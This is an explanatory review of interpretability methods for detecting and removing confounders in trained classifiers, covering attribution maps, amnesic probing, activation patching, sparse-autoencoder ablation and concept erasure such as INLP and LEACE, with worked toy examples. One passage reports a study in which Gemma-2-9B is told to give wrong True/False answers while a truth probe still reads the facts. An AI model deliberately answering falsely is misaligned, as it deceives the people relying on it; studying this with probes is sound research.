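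In one test, networks had to recognise blond hair in portraits, but hair colour was linked to gender in the training data, with only 25 exceptions in each class, out of 5,000. The correlation was 0.85–0.97, and the important regions for the most biased networks included the lower face. As the researchers added exceptions, the correlation fell and the important regions moved towards the hair. Probes could not have shown this change, because they decoded gender almost equally well from the most biased version of one network (AUROC 0.982) and from the balanced version (0.972).

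This comparison requires recorded values of the confounder, enough data to train a balanced network, and images in which the same region shows roughly the same thing. It also doesn't prove that the highlighted regions affect the output. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) tested this by covering the eighth of each image most closely tied to the confounder. If the model's bias came from those regions, the gap in accuracy between groups should have narrowed. It narrowed in some tests and widened in others, including on tissue images from different hospitals. Covering part of an image also makes it look unnatural, so the test is inconclusive.

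Vision transformers can process a picture with some of its tokens missing, so an auditor can remove a patch without painting over it. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2026) removed each of a picture's 196 tokens in turn and recorded how far the probability of the correct class fell. It then divided the largest drop outside the annotators' box around the object by the largest drop inside it. A ratio above 1 means that the most influential patch lies outside the box.

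This method found ImageNet pictures in which a watermark mattered more than the object. A patch that stands out but doesn't affect the output scores zero, so the method avoids the main problem with the watermark maps. For correctly classified pictures, the average ratio was 0.64 for a network trained on labels and 0.35 for DINO, which had the same architecture but learned without labels.

The boxes only roughly show what the model should use. The ratio averaged 4.99 for space bars in the network trained on labels, but ImageNet also has a class for typewriter keyboards, whose pictures are nearly identical. Small objects also leave more patches outside the box, which makes a large maximum there more likely by chance. Because the method removes one patch at a time, it can miss a watermark that covers several redundant patches.

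Another way to test a method is to train a series of models with the artefact in a growing share of one class. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) did this with a patch on small photographs. As the patch became more common in training, a larger share of the most important pixels fell inside it. The patch looked the same throughout, so its salience can't explain the rise. *Hide and Seek* (2026) uses a similar series to check whether the scores for real concepts fall as a classifier comes to rely on a coloured block.

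### What to compare before reading a map

For a visible candidate such as the lens mark, these results support the following procedure:

1. **Make pairs of test images.** Take photographs without the mark and add it to a copy of each.
2. **Train reference models.** Use the same architecture and train one model on photographs without the mark. If possible, train another on photographs where the mark is equally common in both classes. Clark and colleagues found that networks that had never seen the watermark gave it the most importance of all, so comparing a suspect model only with a clean one could make it look innocent.
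3. **Run an edge detector on the same images.** The dark rim of a lens has strong edges, so it will probably stand out without any model.
4. **Measure the importance of the marked area.** Compare its average score per pixel with the average for the whole image, for every model and for the edge detector. Use many images, because the difference between the confounded and balanced networks in the watermark study was too small to see in a single map.
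5. **Treat any excess as a reason for a direct test.** If the suspect model gives the mark clearly more importance than the balanced model does, add and remove the mark and record the change in the logit. If the maps look alike, do the same test anyway, because the watermark maps looked alike even for networks that relied on it.

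## Intervening inside the model to test whether a feature is used

Adding a lens mark to a photograph changes everything the network computes from that photograph. To find out whether one internal representation of the mark affects the diagnosis, an auditor has to edit the activations themselves and let the rest of the network run. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a layer and something to edit in it, such as a probe's direction or a set of sparse-autoencoder features.
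2. Choose the edit. The auditor can ablate the direction, swap in its value from another input, or add a multiple of it.
3. Choose controls, such as the same number of random directions or features. Ideally, these change the activations by as much as the main edit does.
4. Record the output, the reading of a probe for the feature, and whether the output is still well formed. A language model that produces gibberish after an edit reveals little about the feature.

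The three kinds of edit can give different results. Suppose a layer has one neuron equal to the pigment feature a and another equal to the lens mark c, and the logit is 2a + c. For a photograph where both are +1, the logit is 3. Ablating the lens neuron sets it to 0 and lowers the logit to 2. Swapping in its value from a photograph without the mark sets it to −1 and lowers the logit to 1. Subtracting 4 sets it to −3 and lowers the logit to −1, which changes the diagnosis, but no photograph would produce that activation.

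A swap can also test a precise hypothesis. Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first stores the sum of the first two in one neuron, which would hold 4 for the inputs 1, 3 and 5. If so, replacing that neuron's activation with the one recorded for 4, 5 and 6 should change its value from 4 to 9 and the network's output from 9 to 14. Any other output counts against the hypothesis.

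### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, reasoned that if a model uses a property, removing the property should make the model worse at its task. They tested this on BERT's ability to predict words. To remove a property, they trained a linear probe for it, deleted the probe's directions from the activations, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until a new probe did at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label. This method is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP).

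The experiment had two controls. One removed the same number of random directions, to show how much damage any removal would do. The other gave the model the correct labels for the property and retrained its final step. If this didn't restore accuracy, the removal must have taken out more than the property.

BERT's accuracy before any removal was 94%. The table shows what happened when BERT could see the word it had to predict.

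| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal | After adding labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Basic part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
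| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

Probes could detect phrase boundaries well, but removing that information from the model did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal (0.09).

The evidence that BERT uses a feature is good for the basic parts of speech and weak for grammatical relations. Removing grammatical relations took out 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors, which destroys nearly everything, and removing random directions did almost as much damage. When the researchers hid the word from BERT, as in its training, both kinds of removal lowered accuracy to 4.7%, so by their own rule the result is no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations.

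An average can also obscure which words a property matters for. When the word was hidden from the model, removing basic part-of-speech information lowered accuracy on determiners, such as "the", from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%.

INLP removes only what a linear probe can detect, and later layers can sometimes recover the property from what remains. When Elazar and colleagues removed basic part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, with the word visible to the model, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than usual. The model may therefore have used the property even if an edit like this has no effect on the output.

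INLP can also be too imprecise for the random control to work. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reports that random removal hurt performance more than INLP did in two of three cases. This didn't happen with mean projection or LEACE, which are more precise.

### Which features of a truth probe affect the answer

*Decodability is Not Causality* applies this kind of test to single features. The researchers told Gemma-2-9B to give the wrong answer when labeling factual statements "True" or "False". A probe at layer 20 still separated true statements from false ones, with an AUROC of 0.98. They wanted to know which of the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder accounted for the probe's output, and whether the same features affected the model's answer.

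They ranked the features in two ways. The first ranking used the size of w·dᵢ, which measures how closely a feature's direction dᵢ aligns with the probe's weights w. The second used the gradient, which measures how much a small change in the feature would change the difference between the logits for "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

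The researchers then ablated a set of features by subtracting their contributions from the activation vector, h − Σfᵢdᵢ. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Equally large sets that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and random sets flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time. When the researchers chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed. Removing shared features flipped 12.2% of the answers, compared with 8.5% for probe-only features and 1.0% for random ones.

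The next table compares more ways of choosing 16 features, with results averaged over five runs. The last column is the relative change in the probe's reading.

| How the features were chosen | Answers flipped | Change in probe reading |
|---|---|---|
| Probe alignment and activation together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Probe alignment alone | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Gradient alone | 5.4% | 0.06 |
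| At random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

This is good evidence that a probe's largest weights are a poor guide to what the model uses. A feature can align closely with the probe but rarely be active, so removing it changes little. Choosing features by both alignment and activation worked much better, so the probe contained useful information about what affects the answer.

The direction also mattered as a whole, since removing it flipped 18.1% of answers. The researchers conclude that the 16 shared features account for about two-thirds of this effect. But removing those features barely changed the probe's reading, so much of their effect probably came through other directions.

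The study doesn't show that the shared features represent truth. In a test on 800 statements, removing them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Some imbalance was likely because the model had answered "True" 710 times before the removal, and a feature that made the model more inclined to say "True" could have the same effect. Removing the features also lowered accuracy from 40% to 33%, so it didn't make the model more honest.

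The random control is also weak. Most features of a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any given input, so removing 16 random ones changes almost nothing. The features with the highest probe alignment are a stronger control. Removing them took away 13.9% of the activation vector's length, compared with 5.7% for the shared features, but flipped fewer answers. The main results come from one model, one layer and one autoencoder.

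### Directions that carry two features

Editing a direction affects every feature it encodes. In the earlier example of a layer with one neuron for a and one for c, the classifier could compute 2a and ignore the lens mark. Because a and c agree in 90% of photographs, the concept vector for the mark, computed from average activations, is (1.6, 2).

Ablating this direction in a photograph where both neurons are +1 changes their values to about 0.12 and −0.10 and lowers the logit from 2 to 0.24. The classifier never used the lens mark, but this drop makes the mark seem to have supplied nearly all the evidence for melanoma.

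Comparing against random directions wouldn't expose this mistake. In a layer with thousands of neurons, a random direction hardly overlaps with the pigment neuron, so removing it would leave the logit near 2 and make the result for the lens look even more convincing. A better check is to measure the pigment before and after the edit, using a separate probe fitted on balanced data. Balanced data would also correct the concept vector, which would become (0, 2).

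### Causes further upstream

Suppose an early neuron responds to the specialist clinic and affects a lens neuron and, by a separate route, the logit. The lens neuron's activation then predicts the diagnosis, but setting it to another value does not change the logit. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give a similar explanation for why a layer's activations may predict a language model's refusals without causing them.

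In *CRAFT*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem when studying medical models that read both images and text. Such a model may recognise pneumonia on a chest X-ray but deny it when the accompanying text says the patient has no cough. Some attention heads are active whenever this happens, but they may not cause it, because something else, such as an ambiguous image, could affect both the heads and the answer.

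The researchers ran each example with and without the conflicting text. They copied activations from the clean run into the other run to find the layers that mattered, then nearly silenced individual heads in those layers. They selected the heads whose suppression weakened the text's influence but hardly affected accuracy on clean examples. Fewer than 1% of heads qualified. Their interventions reduced the share of answers that followed the misleading text by up to 41 percentage points.

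Because the researchers set the activations directly, the edit causes the resulting change in the output. But a swapped activation carries every difference between the two inputs. If the clean prompt lacks the misleading sentence, the prompts differ in length and vocabulary as well as in what they claim. Swapping in activations from a prompt with a harmless sentence of the same length would help separate the effects of these differences.

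### Activations that no input would produce

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that edits can create combinations of activations that never occur naturally. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin. Taking the first neuron's value from the point (1, 0) and the second's from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle.

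This can activate parts of the network that are normally inactive. In another of their examples, four numbers feed into three hidden units, and the network predicts class A if the units' outputs add up to a positive number. The third unit computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ and outputs zero if the result is negative.

| Input | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | Third unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first example | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
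| Class A, second example | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first example | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, second example | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Class B, first example after the edit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The edit adds the difference between the two class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). It changes the first B example to class A, as intended, but only through the third unit, which no natural example activates. The same edit also changes the second B example to class A through a unit that one of the class A examples uses, and the output alone wouldn't reveal this difference.

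An unnatural activation can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues added a context signal and a third class, C, to the network. The network still classified the edited example as A in most contexts, but as C in some, even though the context signal would normally have been too weak to cause this.

In measurements of three widely used methods, the edited activations differed more from natural ones than natural ones differed from one another. The methods were adding a difference of averages, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping learned subspaces. The difference is harmless if later layers ignore it. To check, an auditor can compare the edited activations with natural ones from the same class and look for units that become active only after the edit.

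Grant and colleagues also trained the swapping method to keep edited activations close to natural ones with the same intended values. On artificial data, this reduced the distance between the edited and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007 without lowering accuracy. This training makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out.

### Patches that work through a dormant path

Swapping the activation along a single direction can change the output even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so the output comes entirely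 from the third.

Now swap the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 from an input of 5 into an input of 1. The formula for the swap is

h_new = h + (v·h_source − v·h)v

The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The difference between the inputs came from the disconnected first unit, and the swap transferred it to the dormant second one, so v only appears to carry the number.

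Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. They gave the model sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to someone, so the correct next word is "Mary". They then searched for a direction along which swapping in the value from a sentence with the names in the other order would make the model favour "John". They measured how much of the difference between the two names' logits the swap removed. A result above 100% means that the model favoured the wrong name on average.

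| What they swapped | Difference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All the hidden neurons in one layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction among those neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that the next weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, without the part that later weights ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

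The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output. When the researchers removed the ignored part of each direction, the direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect, but the one among the hidden neurons lost most of its effect. They concluded that the hidden-neuron direction worked mainly through a dormant path.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. Activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a genuine representation can fail the same test. Their example is the third unit of the copying network, where the swap gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5 when the ignored part of the unit's direction is removed.

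Their calculation leaves the remaining direction shorter than length 1. The same calculation gives 2.6 for the swap along the misleading direction v, which makes v look better than the genuine direction. If both directions are rescaled to length 1, each swap gives 5. The test therefore can't identify the right direction in this small network with either calculation. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the next weights respond to hundreds of different directions.

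Wu and colleagues also argue that changing only 4.2% of answers is effectively a null result. Makelov and colleagues think the logits matter more, because several components usually contribute to the same task, and one can be important without changing the answer by itself.

Also swapping the whole component avoids some of this dispute. In GPT-2, swapping all the hidden neurons, including the direction in question, slightly helped the model give the right answer. In the copying network, fully swapping the first two units leaves the output at 1. If swapping one direction has a large effect but swapping the whole component has none, the effect depends on mixing parts of two inputs, and the model may never do anything similar on its own.

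### Completeness and selectivity

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) propose judging an edit by whether it fully changes the intended property (completeness) and leaves other properties alone (selectivity). They measure both with validation probes, trained on separate data in which the properties are uncorrelated.

If an edit is meant to change "lens present" to "lens absent", and the validation probe then gives "absent" a probability of 80%, completeness is 0.8. For an edit meant to remove the property, the target is 50% for each value. Selectivity compares the change in another property's probability with the largest change possible. If the probability of suspicious pigment moves from 70% to 60%, the change is 0.1 out of a possible 0.7, so selectivity is 1 − 0.1/0.7, or 0.86. Canby and colleagues define reliability as the harmonic mean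 of the two scores, which is low if either score is low. In this example, reliability is 0.83.

Six methods were tested on BERT, which had to choose the right verb form in sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The edits targeted whether the subject ("boy") was singular or plural, and should not have affected the grammatical number of the nearby noun ("keys"). These are the results for the final layer.

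| Method | Kind of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear, sets a new value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear, sets a new value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear, sets a new value | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Nonlinear, sets a new value | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear, removes the property | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear, removes the property | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

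The nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. Edits with higher reliability scores also tended to reduce BERT's accuracy more, as one would expect if BERT uses the subject's number to choose the verb.

The removal methods may score low on completeness partly because of how it is measured. The validation probes were trained only on natural activations, in which the subject is always singular or plural, so they may not assign 50% to each when the information is gone. Canby and colleagues suspect that the idea of a noun with no grammatical number is itself the problem. AlterRep used the same classifiers as INLP but set a new value instead of removing the old one, and it scored far higher.

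*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes a newer method, HDMI, that reached perfect completeness on Llama-3-8B and Pythia-70M. It was more reliable than AlterRep, FGSM and PGD on all but one set of test sentences. However, perfect completeness only means that the validation probe detects the new value, which could happen even with an activation that no input would produce. An auditor should therefore report these scores with the edited activations' distance from natural ones.

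### Which claims the evidence permits

Joshi and colleagues sort claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. Its rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual, and evidence from one rung doesn't support a claim on a higher one. Applied to the lens mark, the ladder looks like this:

| Rung | Evidence | Permitted claim | Claim that needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
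| Association | A probe reads the mark from a layer | The mark is decodable there | The diagnosis depends on it |
| Intervention | Editing a direction lowers the average melanoma logit | This edit affects the output on photographs like these | This is the only route, or the edit will work at another hospital |
| Counterfactual | The edit would have corrected a particular false alarm | The edit would have changed this diagnosis | It would correct other false alarms |

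A network's computation is repeatable, so an auditor can often test the counterfactual claim in the last row by rerunning the same photograph with the edit. It is much harder, for the reasons above, to show that the edit had the same effect as removing the lens from the scene would have had.

Researchers also often confuse sufficiency with necessity. If swapping a direction changes the diagnosis, the swap is sufficient to change it under those conditions. The model might still reach the original diagnosis without that direction, because another path could produce it. Joshi and colleagues recommend testing for both by swapping activations from a normal run into an altered one, and from the altered run into the normal one.

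A comparison of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence for each found that about half were worded in a way that could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. The count depends on how common verbs such as "encodes" are interpreted, since some researchers use that word only to mean that a probe works.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want authors to declare what their causal claims take for granted. An identification assumption is a condition that has to hold for the data to support a causal conclusion. Their proposal has five parts:

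1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. If it is, name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the results would change if it were false, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

For a swap of the lens direction, the listed assumptions might be that the direction carries the mark but not the pigment, that the swap doesn't activate a dormant path, and that the logit is the right thing to measure. A balanced probe for pigment would test the first assumption. If that assumption failed, the experiment would no longer be evidence about the lens in particular.

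Lin and Liu found no dedicated section on assumptions in any of 30 papers, but the coders worked from titles, abstracts and basic publication details, so they would have missed a section in the main text. A smaller audit of ten papers included the main text and also found no such section, although six of the papers discussed some assumptions informally. The ten papers weren't a random sample, and only one person coded them.

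### Judging an edit by its usefulness

Some researchers think interpretability doesn't need this much causal theory. According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should choose test tasks that bring them closer to a practical goal and judge a method by its results on those tasks. By that standard, silencing the heads that Zhu and colleagues found could be worthwhile even if other heads in the model do the same thing.

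Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would fail elsewhere. They cite probes built on sparse-autoencoder features that stopped working when the data changed. Lin and Liu disagree less with the practical approach, since their proposal applies only to papers that make causal claims.

Both positions seem reasonable for different purposes. If a clinic suppresses a direction and gets fewer false alarms on new patients without missing more melanomas, it has good evidence that the edit helps there, whatever the direction represents. But it would have to repeat the test after buying a new camera, because it wouldn't know whether the edit worked by removing the lens mark or by changing something else about the old camera's pictures.

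## Removing a known confounder from a trained model

If an audit shows that a skin classifier relies on the lens mark, the most thorough solution is to collect better data and train again. That is often too expensive, so researchers try to repair the existing model by erasing information about the mark from its activations or changing the later layers so they no longer use it. Most of these methods need examples labelled for the confounder, and several can fail because of the same correlation that led the model to rely on the mark.

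### Erasing what a linear probe can read

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which amnesic probing uses to delete one probe direction after another. A property is linearly guarded once no linear classifier can predict it better than guessing the most common label. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors to remove gender associations. A linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%.

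*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush (2022)* compared those 35 rounds of INLP with a single projection along the difference between the two groups' average vectors. The single projection removed gender information about as well and preserved more of the other information. INLP did better on one measure of bias, but adding random projections after the single one produced a similar improvement, so INLP's extra rounds probably weren't removing subtler traces of gender.

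*LEACE* (2023) explains why one projection can be enough. It proves that a property is linearly guarded exactly when the average activation vector is the same for every value of the property. This is equivalent to every neuron having zero covariance with it. The method of the same name, least-squares concept erasure, achieves this with the smallest possible edit in mean squared distance:

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

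Here μ is the average activation vector. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P projects onto the directions that covary with the property, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. LEACE removed 17 dimensions to erase 18 part-of-speech tags from a layer of BERT, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left some of the information.

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers, and only the data used to fit the eraser. Later layers of a network aren't linear, so they may recover the property. *LEACE* therefore also describes concept scrubbing, which fits an eraser to each layer in turn. Scrubbing part-of-speech information from LLaMA-7B, a language model, raised its loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. An older eraser that ignores correlations between neurons raised the loss to 3.24, presumably because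 it removed other information too.

### What erasure does to a and c

Take the layer from earlier with one neuron equal to the pigment feature a and another equal to the lens mark c. On the confounded photographs, the difference of means for the mark points along (0.8, 1). Projecting out this direction leaves only the part along (1, −0.8), which is proportional to

r = a − 0.8c

LEACE leaves the same quantity, but puts it all in the first neuron and sets the second to zero. On the confounded photographs:

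- Cov(r, c) = 0.8 − 0.8 = 0
- Cov(r, a) = 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36
- Var(r) = 1 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36

The correlation with the lens mark is now zero, as intended. But the correlation with the pigment, which the layer originally represented exactly, has fallen to 0.36/√0.36, or 0.6.

If we apply the same eraser to balanced photographs, where a and c are uncorrelated, r has a covariance of −0.8 with c and a variance of 1.64. The correlation between r and c is therefore −0.8/1.28, or about −0.62. The lens mark's effect has returned with the opposite sign, so the mark now makes a lesion look less suspicious.

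In this simple layer, the sign of r still identifies the pigment correctly, because r is ±0.2 when the two features agree and ±1.8 when they don't. A nonlinear classifier could also use these values to recover the mark. Real activations are noisier. If each neuron had independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the sign of the pigment neuron would be right about 98% of the time before erasure, but the sign of r would be right about 66% of the time on the confounded photographs.

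INLP does even worse here. Its first probe reads the mark from the lens neuron, and projecting out that direction leaves only the pigment. But the pigment predicts the mark with 90% accuracy, so the second round removes the pigment too, leaving nothing in the layer.

An eraser fitted to confounded data therefore damages the core feature, and it works only while the correlation holds. Fitting it to balanced photographs solves both problems in this example. The difference of means is then (0, 2), and projecting out that direction removes the lens neuron and leaves the pigment intact.

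### Why a probe can point in the wrong direction

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that even the first round of INLP can do damage under conditions that look ideal. They make three main assumptions:

- Separate neurons hold the core features and the confounder.
- The confounder's neurons are enough for a linear probe to classify every training example correctly.
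- For the examples closest to that probe's boundary, the core features also predict the confounder perfectly.

They also assume that the network is frozen, that the activations are centred on zero, and that training finds the boundary with the largest margin (the distance from the boundary to the nearest example). Logistic regression approaches this boundary if it trains long enough on separable data. Under these conditions, the probe puts some weight on the core features even though this doesn't make it more accurate.

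For example, suppose the lens neuron is ±3 when the mark is clearly present or absent and ±1 in borderline cases. The pigment neuron is ±1 and agrees with the mark in every borderline case, but not in every clear one. A probe that uses only the lens neuron has a margin of 1. A probe that weights both neurons equally has a margin of 1.41, because the borderline photograph at (pigment, lens) = (1, 1) and the clear one at (−1, 3) are both 2/√2 from its boundary. Training therefore produces the second probe, which has the larger margin.

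Projecting out (1, 1) moves the photograph at (1, 1) to (0, 0), which erases its pigment along with its mark. It also moves a suspicious lesion with a clear mark from (1, 3) to (−1, 1). A classifier that had relied only on pigment, and so didn't need fixing, would now call this lesion benign. Later rounds of projection can't undo the mixing, and enough of them can remove everything in the representation.

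Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern on four text datasets. As the correlation between task and confounder rose, INLP removed more of the information needed for the task, until the classifier was guessing. It also harmed classifiers that hadn't used the confounder. This is a problem for amnesic probing, which treats a drop in accuracy after INLP as evidence that the model used the property.

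The third assumption doesn't always hold. In the layer with a and c, every photograph is equally close to the boundary, including the ones where the features disagree, so the damage happens in the second round rather than the first. LEACE also avoids the problem with margins, because it uses averages over all the examples instead of training a probe, but it still has the problem with correlations, as the calculation above shows.

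### Erasing within each diagnosis

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this second problem isn't specific to LEACE. Suppose photographs with and without the lens mark have the same average activations within each diagnosis, melanoma or benign. If the classifier scores melanomas higher on average, and melanomas more often have the mark, then marked photographs must have a higher average score overall. Forcing the overall averages to be equal therefore either removes the linear signal for melanoma or adds a difference between marked and unmarked photographs with the same diagnosis.

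The alternative is to equalise the averages only within each diagnosis. Ravfogel and colleagues had already suggested a version of this for INLP, training each round's probe on examples from one class. He and colleagues adapted LEACE in the same way. If the pigment determines the diagnosis, the pigment neuron is constant within each diagnosis and only the lens neuron varies with the mark. The adapted eraser replaces the lens neuron's activation with 0.8a, the best linear prediction of that activation from the pigment, so only the pigment information remains.

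| Eraser fitted to the confounded photographs | What is left | Correlation with a and c, confounded | Correlation with a and c, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Nothing | – | – |
| LEACE | a − 0.8c | 0.60 and 0 | 0.78 and −0.62 |
| LEACE within each diagnosis | a | 1 and 0.80 | 1 and 0 |

The successful eraser leaves a correlation of 0.80 with the lens mark on the confounded photographs. An auditor who expected the accuracy of a probe for the mark to drop to 50% on those photographs would reject the best of the three erasers.

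He and colleagues tested both versions of LEACE on chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the property to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. The researchers were mainly interested in privacy, since a tube reveals a patient's treatment, but tubes are also a known confounder for such classifiers.

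| AUROC on new patients | No erasure | LEACE | LEACE within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, nonlinear classifier | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube among patients with the same diagnosis, linear probe | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube among patients with the same diagnosis, best probe | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

After ordinary LEACE, the linear classifier detected treated lungs less reliably than untreated ones, the same reversal as in a − 0.8c. Erasing within each diagnosis avoided most of the loss. But neither version removed all information about the tube. Nonlinear probes could still detect it, and LEACE's guarantee didn't fully carry over to new patients. Only about 100 of the images used for fitting showed a tube without a collapsed lung, which is very few for estimating a direction in 768 dimensions.

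Two common checks would have missed this. A linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE, as LEACE guarantees. On new patients, the best probe scored 0.804 overall, below the 0.886 achievable by predicting the tube from the diagnosis alone.

The researchers also tried SPLINCE, an eraser designed to preserve the covariance with the task. It made almost no difference to retrained linear classifiers, because it deletes the same direction as LEACE. On 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity portraits, erasing within classes helped when the attributes were strongly correlated. Across all pairs, most of which were weakly correlated, the benefit wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

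### Retraining the last layer

An auditor can also leave the confounder in the representation and change how the classifier uses it. In deep feature reweighting (DFR), the auditor retrains only the last layer, using a small set with equal numbers of examples from every combination of class and confounder. If the original logit is 2a + c, retraining on balanced photographs labelled by pigment pushes the weight on c towards zero.

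The lens mark stays in the representation, as the coloured patch did in the ISIC experiment, so an auditor has to check the outputs instead of probing for the mark.

Retraining should use images the network hasn't seen. The network may have memorised the few unusual examples in its training set. If so, it already classifies them correctly, and retraining on them would correct almost nothing.

### Subtracting the confounder's contribution

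Chaibub Neto (2020), in *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models*, estimates what each neuron's activation would have been without the confounder. For each neuron Xⱼ in the last hidden layer, fit a linear regression on the training data:

Xⱼ = μⱼ + βⱼY + γⱼC + Wⱼ

Y is the class, C is the confounder and Wⱼ is the remainder. The method then subtracts γⱼC from the neuron's activation and trains a new classifier on the corrected activations.

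The regression has to include the class. In the layer with a and c, where a gives the class, γ is then 0 for the pigment neuron and 1 for the lens neuron, so the adjustment leaves (a, 0). A regression on the lens mark alone would give the pigment neuron a coefficient of 0.8, and the adjustment would leave a − 0.8c again.

He and colleagues observed the harm this causes when they tested a published method that leaves out the class. The method added information about the tube to the activations. Among patients with the same diagnosis, it raised a nonlinear probe's AUROC for the tube by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with no erasure, depending on the foundation model.

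Chaibub Neto tested the adjustment on images of digits and clothing, coloured red or green so that colour predicted the class. The adjusted classifiers still performed well when the link between colour and class weakened in the test data. When the link stayed the same, they did worse than unadjusted classifiers because they could no longer use the colour.

The main practical drawback is that the adjustment requires the confounder's value for every new image. This value is easy to get if the confounder is the hospital, but harder if it is a faint mark that someone first has to find.

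### Correcting the model along an artefact direction

Class artifact compensation (ClArC) is a family of methods that use a concept vector for the confounder. The projective version, P-ClArC, applies

h′ = (I − vvᵀ)h + vvᵀz

where v is the concept vector scaled to length 1, and z is the average activation vector of examples without the artefact. This gives every image the same amount of the artefact direction, set at the level of a typical clean image.

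Delzer and Bender recommend computing v from examples of a single class, because otherwise it also points towards the core feature. Among photographs with suspicious pigment, the difference of means is (0, 2), so v is (0, 1) and the projection sets the lens neuron to −1 in every photograph. The logit 2a + c becomes 2a − 1, which has the right sign for both kinds of lesion. Delzer and Bender also found that concept vectors built from activation patterns usually worked better than those built from classifier weights.

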